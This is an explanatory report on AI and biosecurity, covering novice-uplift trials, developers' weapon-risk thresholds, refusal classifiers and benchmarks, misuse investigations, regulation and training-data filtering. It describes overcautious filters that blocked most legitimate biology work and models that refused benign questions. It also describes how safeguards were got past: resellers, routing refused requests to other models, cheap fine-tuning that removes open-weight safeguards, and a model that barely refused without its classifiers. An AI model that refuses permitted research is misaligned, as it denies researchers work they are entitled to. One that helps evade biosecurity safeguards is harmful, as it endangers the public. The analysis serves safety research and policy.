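One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about practical problems in virology. Novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, while expert virologists working without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that experts had also taken. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, so these scores don't show how well they would do in their own laboratories.

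The only benchmark where AI did not help was a long virology exercise in which the researchers gave both groups the main scientific paper behind it. People without AI scored 58.2% and people with AI 53.4%, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed AI's advantage, because nobody had to search for it. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other benchmarks may have come from helping people find the right knowledge. But the exercise had other problems, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to answer.

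Chatbots working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, chatbots alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. The novices did better when they accepted more of what the chatbot told them. In written responses, nearly 90% of the AI users gave no indication that safeguards had caused them difficulty. This was not a test of the safeguards, but it suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 did little to hinder this kind of work.

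### Why the results differ

The kind of work probably explains most of the difference. A novice at a computer can get full credit for copying a correct answer without understanding it, while a novice in a laboratory still has to carry it out. Newer models can't explain the difference, because both teams used much the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

Benchmark questions also omit part of the task a novice faces, because an expert has already identified what matters and described it in the right technical terms. Hong and colleagues point out that a beginner at the bench may not know what to ask or may not recognise an incomplete answer. In their trial, participants who used the chatbots more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined one.

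Mistakes also matter more in laboratory work than on a benchmark, where each correct answer earns credit. The novices scored 27.7% on hard virology questions, which was better than the experts, but they were still wrong most of the time. In a procedure with many steps, one bad step may make the whole procedure fail, and the person may lose days before finding out.

Zhang and colleagues write that chatbots may be lowering the barriers of specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge. Their computer study is good evidence for expertise that people can put into words, but much weaker evidence for tacit knowledge, because no participant did any laboratory work. They call the effect in real laboratories "an urgent open question". The Active Site trial is a better guide than the computer study to what novices could physically do with the models of 2025, though not to how much specialist knowledge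 they could reach.

### What developers conclude about their 2026 models

AI companies release new models too often to run an eight-week laboratory trial for each one, so they rely on faster tests. Anthropic uses the results to judge whether its models have reached either of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

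Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, applies these thresholds to both, which are the same underlying model. Fable is the public version, with filters on biology, and Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, but says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has. It found that the model could give specific, usable information and save even specialists a lot of time. The model also scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 22%. Anthropic's decision to take precautions rests on this strong indirect evidence rather than on direct observation of a novice succeeding.

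Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence against this conclusion came from an exercise in planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist produced better plans than all three pairs with one. The pairs had 16 hours, and the graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

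This result is striking, but it rests on six pairs, all of whom had AI, so the time saved is the graders' estimate and not a comparison with people who did the same work without it. The outcome was a plan that nobody carried out. The result still suggests that AI can make up for a specialism that a trained biologist lacks, whereas the 2023 debate was about lone novices.

In another test, five three-person teams used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Teams without the relevant expertise reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but the least in acquiring and producing an agent. Anthropic's testers also found that the model rarely produced new ideas they considered worthwhile, that its assessments were too optimistic, and that it sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued anyway. Anthropic cites the model's poor strategic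 judgement and weak open-ended thinking as the main reasons for keeping it below CB-2.

Even so, Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It expects the model to make expert teams working on new weapons faster and materially more likely to succeed. The testers found that users with more expertise got more out of the model, so skilled people may gain at least as much as novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) gives some sign that such people are interested. It reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

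Anthropic has judged its later models the same way. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, released in September, "with some uncertainty". The current version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division between a filtered public model and one for approved organisations.

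In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2. According to the passages he quotes, 13 of the 16 participants in an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report so far has scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

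OpenAI was similarly cautious when it launched ChatGPT agent in 2025. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A company may therefore classify a system at this level only because it is unwilling to assume that the system lacks the capability.

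### Biological design tools

Trials with novices reveal little about biological design tools, because most people who use these tools are already skilled. The fullest official assessment is *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, which the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published in March 2025. Its committee found that the tools could design fairly simple things, such as individual molecules, including toxins. It found no tool that could design a new virus from scratch, and thought the data to train such a tool did not exist. It also stressed that somebody still has to make and test whatever a computer designs.

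Part of that assessment soon needed revising. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues, at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, reported using AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses do not infect people, and the researchers hope to use them against bacterial infections that resist treatment.

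The announcement showed that AI can design a whole working virus, at least a very small one. But the team based its designs on a virus that biologists have studied for decades, and most of the designs failed. Viruses that infect people or animals have far more complicated hosts, and there is less suitable data about what makes these viruses work. The project also needed an experienced laboratory, so the committee's point about making and testing still holds. In Sandbrink's terms, this is evidence that AI is raising the limit of what experts can do, but not that more people can do it.

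General-purpose models are now taking over some of the work of specialised design tools. In one of Anthropic's tests, models received measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicted how others would perform and designed new ones. Dyno Therapeutics had given the same problem to 57 people since 2018, many of them strong candidates for jobs in the field. On average, Mythos 5 did better than three-quarters of them at design and nine-tenths at prediction. Anthropic calls such skills necessary but insufficient for designing dangerous agents. On a related task, designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page gives the newer model a score of 85.1%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. If this continues, a policy that covers only specialised tools, or only chatbots, will miss some of the systems it is meant to control.

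### Objections to the evidence

The Active Site trial is arguably out of date, because its participants used models from mid-2025, several generations behind those on sale now. Hong and colleagues say their figures may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced systems. They note that newer biology assistants make fewer of the errors that held their participants back, and that people are getting better at using AI. They also did not test AI connected to automated laboratory equipment, which could take over some of the handwork. The trial is therefore a useful baseline, but it offers little reassurance about Mythos 5.2.

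Arms-control scholars also object that completing the tasks in either February study would not produce a weapon. The laboratory trial ended with a small quantity of a harmless virus, and Aum Shinrikyo's failures show how much can go wrong outside such tasks. Hong and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their results whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. A higher success rate with newer models would be worrying, but it would be evidence about only some of the barriers to making a weapon.

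The developers' evidence is more recent, but most of it is indirect. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the biological designs from its pre-release evaluations would work. Expert testers judged the catastrophic scenarios they had developed with the model to be largely feasible, but they were assessing their own work. Anthropic discounts its results somewhat because, in its experience, AI does better on well-defined tests than in everyday use. The results could also understate a model's abilities, since testers may fail to elicit its best performance.

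Outside readers have also questioned how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz asks what result would have been high enough, and describes such decisions as ultimately "a function of vibes". The threshold has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated definition for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. The change may be justified, but it makes successive findings that models did not cross the threshold harder to compare.

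*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September system card, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It criticizes the conclusion for relying on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. It also argues that Anthropic may have given the model too little computing time on one automated test, and so underestimated it. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers. They want a third party to see the unpublished results and state its own conclusions before models become more capable.

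## Filtering what models say and watching who asks

Anthropic treats Claude Fable 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make a known weapon (its CB-1 threshold), yet it sells the model to the public. OpenAI is in much the same position. Both companies rely on safeguards that keep the public from getting some of the biological information their models can provide. Some of these safeguards depend on the wording of a request, and others on the person or organisation making it.

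### The path of a request

When someone asks a chatbot about a dangerous virus, the model itself may decline to answer because its developer trained it to. This refusal can depend on the whole conversation, but it is a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) points out that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

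Developers therefore add classifiers, which are usually smaller than the main model and read both requests and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company makes one. Its staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow or block. They turn the rules into examples and train the classifier on them. Because the classifier is separate, the company can tighten or loosen it within weeks without changing the main model.

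When a classifier flags an exchange as dangerous, many services block it. Fable 5 instead passes the request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. A student whose harmless question was flagged still gets a decent answer, while someone with a harmful purpose gets less help than Fable 5 could have given. The amount of help depends on the weaker model, which needs its own safeguards.

Account monitoring covers a longer period. Some misuse consists of many requests that each look innocent, so a company has to keep records to notice it. Anthropic stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days by default. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company promises not to train new models on this data and to log every time staff look at it. It has since developed an alternative for business customers who want more privacy, which keeps the records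 on the customer's own storage and runs automated checks there.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators respond to an alert by reviewing the activity, trying to identify who is behind it, banning the accounts and using what they learn to improve the filters. OpenAI also has a milder response than a ban. It trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

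Trusted access loosens the filters for people whom the company has vetted. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and what they want to do. Accepted institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI keeps monitoring them, and the system still blocks anything associated with weaponization. The terms limit them to the uses in their approved application, such as developing vaccines or diagnostic tests.

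### The Claude Fable 5 filter

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June 2026 the company was no longer sure that this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific work and it worried about well-resourced people seeking help with very risky research. It therefore launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. Soon after the launch, on 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a different reason, a US export-control directive. It later restored both models.

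A classifier can stop a harmless request (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). A developer can reduce false negatives by making the classifier more cautious, but it will then stop more harmless requests. Reducing both requires a classifier that is better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

Anthropic chose caution because it considered false negatives much worse than false positives. A false positive annoys a user or delays some research, while a false negative could in the worst case contribute to a catastrophe. As a safety margin, the company even chose to block some requests that it thought were very likely benign. It says waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months, including for the great majority of users who never ask about biology.

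At launch, Anthropic reported that its filters on all subjects together were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. But nearly everything biologists wanted to ask was in the blocked area. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work.

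The 85% figure measures how much less often the filter intervened, not how accurate it became. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research requests, but its announcement gives no comparable figure for false negatives. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the model had become easier to misuse.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. These subjects are difficult to filter because much of the work is dual use. Researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from studies of toxic components in snake venom. A filter that blocks everyone who asks about toxins will therefore block some researchers who are looking for new medicines.

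Anthropic's own results suggest that this loss to researchers is large. Its protein specialists found that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. Researchers who could use only Fable missed much of this benefit. In late August the company offered scientists new plans and up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists still had to use its Opus models.

Anthropic's remedy is trusted access. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that the company developed with the US government. Approved scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with filters suited to professional research, while everyone else's research questions still go to an Opus model. At first only some US organisations could take part. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. This is a sensible way to reduce false positives among professionals,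 but it makes access to a leading scientific tool depend on a company's approval and, for now, on one government's cooperation.

### Measuring refusals from outside

Companies publish some figures about their own filters, but they choose what to measure. BioTIER, a benchmark from SecureBio, applies the same test to everyone. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 prompts, which went through three rounds of expert review. They sorted the prompts into three tiers:

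- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers a narrow set of the most dangerous topics.
- **Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern** (149 prompts) covers risky topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers benign questions, including some that are close to the boundary.

A model for the general public should refuse the 398 prompts in the top two tiers and answer the rest. The researchers gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. They counted a response as an answer if it contained the substance of what the user had asked for, whether or not it was correct. BioTIER therefore measures which prompts a model will answer, and a high score for answering risky ones does not prove that the answers would help anyone.

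The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of the risky prompts, while the most permissive refused 5.6%. Open-weight models all ranked in the lower half, and the strictest of them refused 47.1%. The four strictest models overall shared a weakness on one theme, which the researchers did not name and which accounted for more than 40% of the risky prompts those models answered.

Stricter models also refused more safe questions. Most models answered more than 98% of the Related Biology prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. It erred mostly on questions close to the boundary, and most of the other strict models answered over 85%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off "real but bounded". Developers have handled it differently. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model answered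 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones.

Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July. Three of them had changed a good deal within weeks:

| Model | Risky prompts refused in May | Risky prompts refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

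Gemini's improvement is the most informative of these changes. In May all its refusals came from the model itself, but by July nearly all came from a filter on Google's service. Gemini still answered almost as many benign prompts, so at least in this case a developer made its model much stricter with little effect on ordinary users.

SecureBio now repeats the test regularly and publishes the results. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign and near-boundary prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the risky ones. This supports Anthropic's claim that it is reducing false positives, though in late October the model refused most of a set of questions that everybody should be able to ask. Over roughly the same month, Grok 4.7's refusals of risky prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. A company's safety documents describe its filters around the time of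 release, so regulators or customers who rely on them may have outdated information within weeks.

Filters do worse when the danger is less obvious. The software company LatchBio built a test for AI agents from 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a biosecurity hazard. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that agents refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, depending on the model and the software around it. When asked to carry out the tasks directly, models refused the legitimate ones more often than the hazardous ones. xAI reports that its Grok 4.6 was the only model to handle more than half of both the legitimate and the hazardous tasks correctly, though it still failed to refuse about four in ten of the hazardous ones.

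The two benchmarks are compatible. BioTIER mostly tests whether a system can detect a dangerous subject, which the best systems do well. LatchBio's also tests whether it can detect a dangerous purpose in work on an ordinary-looking subject. The BWC's ban also depends on purpose, but a few pages of text often give a classifier little evidence of it.

### The missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra

Outside testers can also examine a model before its release. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the model was released. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. Testing a version with the biological classifiers off let SecureBio find out how much the model would refuse by itself.

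That version refused only 2.1% of one set of high-risk requests, while comparable versions of earlier OpenAI models had refused them all. In some cases the model replaced the most dangerous part of the request with something harmless and kept helping. This reduced the immediate risk but still gave the user an approach that might work for a harmful purpose. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings within four days. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the set with the classifiers still off.

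Versions with the full set of safeguards intended for the public refused these requests throughout, so the weakness was in a second line of defence. It still mattered because OpenAI switches off some classifiers for trusted users, and classifiers can fail. In either case, the model's own refusals may be the only safeguard left. The correction is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model before release, but weaker evidence about the model's refusals in general, because OpenAI made the change after learning how the model had done on this test.

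### Five cases from 2026

The scientists in September's CBS News report were among the users described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic's report gives five examples of people who used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence before. Two cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one was about how a group of viruses evades the immune system, and two were about toxins. None involved a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

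The first investigation began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application in May 2026. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. Some requests that Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts and told governments and other AI companies what it had found. The platform's operator regained access within days, and Claude later helped edit documents from the same research programme.

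The filters had more effect in the second case. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus, but used only two of Anthropic's weaker models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and gave limited uplift. BioTIER's results are consistent with this account: two of Anthropic's older or smaller models refused only 28% and 41% of the risky prompts. Concentrating safeguards on the strongest models can work if the less protected ones are too weak to help much.

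That condition was less secure in the third case. A customer of another unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. The classifiers did not intervene, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. But knowing which genes weaken a virus when removed can also help someone who wants to keep or strengthen those genes. By August, Fable 5 was also rerouting its blocked biology requests to Opus 5, so those requests did not necessarily go to a model that could do little.

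The two toxin projects went ahead almost unhindered. Both had largely therapeutic aims, such as finding new painkillers, and both had links to state research programmes. Anthropic says the classifier did little to stop them because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, not to judge new molecules that could become drugs or poisons. One researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports, which looks suspicious, though a scientist might also do this to protect unpublished work.

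Anthropic did not establish that any of these people wanted to make a weapon, and it explicitly does not claim that they did. In the toxin cases, it banned the accounts for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service, which was much easier to show than a hostile purpose. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in remarks that Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes from the New York Times. Engadget's headline makes a stronger claim about the scientists' purpose than Anthropic did.

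Scientists in a weapons programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If that happened again, even a full record of a scientist's conversations with a chatbot might contain no sign of the programme's real aim. Unless the scientist's institution was hiding the programme, it would have more evidence, because it could inspect the laboratory and ask about the funding.

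The five cases are also only the most notable ones. In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that state-linked scientists often evade its controls to do dual-use research, but it does not conclude that Claude is bringing an attack closer. Anthropic withheld identifying details, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation of each case.

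These users were working scientists with institutions behind them, and at least some had laboratories and materials suited to dangerous work. They already had much of the tacit knowledge and support that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the main barrier. They wanted Claude to speed up their planning, analysis and writing. A filter that withholds basic knowledge about known weapons does little to hinder such people. Anthropic now believes it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only by combining filters with checks on who the user is.

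Vetting users can exclude anonymous accounts and unsuitable institutions, and it gives the company somebody to hold responsible. But it cannot by itself distinguish between two real virologists with different intentions. A scientist in a secret state programme may have good qualifications, a respectable employer and a plausible medical project, and once accepted would receive a more capable and less restricted model.

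### Gaps between companies

Each of these safeguards covers only the models of the company that maintains it. In BioTIER, the most permissive model answered 95.2% of the risky prompts. Adding five others raised the total only to 97.5%, so a person would not have to try many models to get an answer. Marshall and colleagues conclude that one model's refusal policy, however strict, gives incomplete protection.

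The permissive models tend to be less capable, though. If the strongest models are also the best protected, filters still deny would-be attackers the most useful help. But weaker models are improving, and a filter on this year's leading model will do less good once an unfiltered model can do the same things. Determined users also sometimes get past existing filters, and Anthropic thinks preventing this completely is probably impossible.

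### What obliges companies to keep filters

Companies first adopted these safeguards under policies they wrote themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities, which is why the company protected Claude Opus 4 more strictly. OpenAI has a similar policy. These policies have had effects, including the loss of biology customers for Fable 5. But a company can revise its own policy, and a competitor may have a weaker one.

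California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes such policies mandatory for some developers. Those that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must follow it. These risks include expert-level help with a biological weapon if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The law excludes information available in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model, so its test is close to the idea of uplift. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

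New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It also requires companies to publish a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Neither law specifies which biology questions a company's model must refuse, how many mistakes its classifier may make, or how much legitimate research a filter may block. SB 53 mainly requires a developer to follow its own framework. This would make it risky for Anthropic to quietly abandon a published commitment, but a company that promises less has fewer obligations.

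The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, not merely keep whatever promises they have made. They must also evaluate their models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Marshall and colleagues note that the Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act does not prescribe a biology filter either, but its voluntary code of practice names biological weapons as a risk that signatories must assess. The code lists possible safeguards, including filtering requests and answers, training models to refuse and limiting access to vetted users. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

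In the United States, developers still consult the federal government voluntarily before they release a model. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report growing calls to replace this with government review in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them that the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. SecureBio could find the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI chose to give it access, including to versions that the public never sees.

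## Restricting model weights and training data

OpenAI could correct the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra because the model was still on OpenAI's own machines. Classifiers and account monitoring also run on the developer's machines, so anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without them. Further training can also remove safeguards built into an open-weight model, such as trained refusals. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, add that a developer who has published the weights can no longer monitor how people use the model or revoke anyone's access.

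Publishing a model's weights is also permanent, as the International AI Safety Report warns in a passage quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). If testers find a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer of a closed model can add a filter, but the developer of an open one can only improve the safeguards on later models. Open weights also have advantages. Researchers can inspect and adapt the model without a company's permission, and control over the technology is less concentrated in a few firms.

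### Closed weights and staged release

The simplest proposal is for developers to keep the weights of their most capable models private, as they do for most leading chatbots, so that nobody outside the company can copy or alter them. This works only if nobody steals the weights, so it also requires good security. Much of the burden falls on outside scientists, who can't study the model closely or adapt it to their own work. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) says that limited access may also leave outsiders knowing less about what a model can do, making it harder to decide how to govern it.

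In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group first and admits more users as it learns about the risks. OpenAI has taken this approach with GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that it supplies to vetted partners, including some in biodefence, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026). The developer may not be alone in deciding who gets access. In spring 2026 Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies to the users of its Mythos model, for a total of about 120. *Five Things* (2026), a different newsletter, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House resisted because of security concerns and doubts about whether there was enough computing power.

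A developer can stop or reverse a staged release until it publishes the weights. If publication is the last stage, the earlier stages only give the developer time to learn what the model can do, and don't make the model safer once the weights are public.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a developer removes hazardous material from the training data before training, every copy of the model's weights will lack that information. This makes data filtering attractive for open-weight models, but it withholds the information from every user, including people who need it to develop vaccines.

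O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran the best-known early test of filtering hazardous biology out of training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain hazardous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9.4% of all documents depending on the stage of training. In a milder version, they ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those it rated harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

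The researchers measured the effect of filtering with public questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test that was hardest to pass by guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as models whose safeguards were added after training.

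That was a large improvement, but the earlier standard was very low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that undoing the 2025 safeguard would take less than $100 of computing time. The figure assumes that a person already has suitable data, and some people would lack the skill. Even so, the computing cost would not hinder a group that could afford a laboratory.

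O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use hazardous information if someone supplies it. They argue that anyone who can find the information could also read it without the model, so the model would add little. The virology exercise offers some support for this, because AI gave novices no advantage once everybody had the main scientific paper. However, a chatbot might still explain a difficult paper to a beginner.

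Later work suggests that filtering has more effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology, using a method that cut out short fragments of text instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, producing a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

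The filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford could still train such models to refuse medical questions, which addresses the concern that a model must understand a danger to decline to discuss it. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. Medicine is also a broad and easily recognised subject, and hazardous virology may be harder to separate from useful virology.

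*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to restrict sensitive knowledge while keeping it available to legitimate users. A developer could already train one model with virology and another without it, but training several large models is prohibitively expensive. The method instead trains a single model with removable modules, each of which learns one sensitive subject. The developer can switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it out for the public. In the main experiment, which used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, removing a module left a model that behaved much like one never trained on that subject. Training the modular model cost a fifth as much as training five separately filtered models. The researchers tested the method on models of up to 5 billion parameters,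 and only against an attacker with limited resources.

Some leading companies already filter their data. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the group supplied lists of dangerous biological topics used in designing several frontier models. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers that mentioned filtering had explained precisely what they removed or how they judged the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the published research applies to the models people use.

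### Viruses and biological models

Data filtering matters even more for biological design tools than for chatbots. Most of these tools process sequences or molecular structures instead of sentences, so they cannot detect a user's intent or be trained to refuse requests as chatbots can. Chan and colleagues conclude that safeguards for these tools must rely mainly on controls on data and access.

A few developers have removed viral data from their training sets. The team behind Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, removed many viral proteins from the training data of its public version. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models did worse on tasks involving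 viruses as a result. Later research on Evo 2 found that others could partly restore what its developers had withheld.

Maiwald and colleagues measured how well filtering viral data out of training sets works and how long the effect lasts. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with different amounts of that data removed. They tested how well each model predicted missing parts of proteins, the effects of mutations, and which parts of a protein touch when it folds.

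Filtering the training data made the models worse with viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely intact. As the models became larger, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much skill as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The 36% figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), and one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss.

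Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 of computing time, even for the largest model tested. The cost rose with model size, so filtering could become a more serious obstacle for much larger models, but most biological models are small. The study covers only one family of models. It also measures skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate the second from the first.

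In a model with 650 million parameters, a broad filter removed 42 times as much data as a narrow one but weakened performance on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. This suggests that developers can have an effect without discarding all data about viruses, although broader filters had a greater advantage in the larger models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

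### Grading pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues have the most detailed plan for controlling training data. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from each kind of data. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
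| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most of biology | Open |
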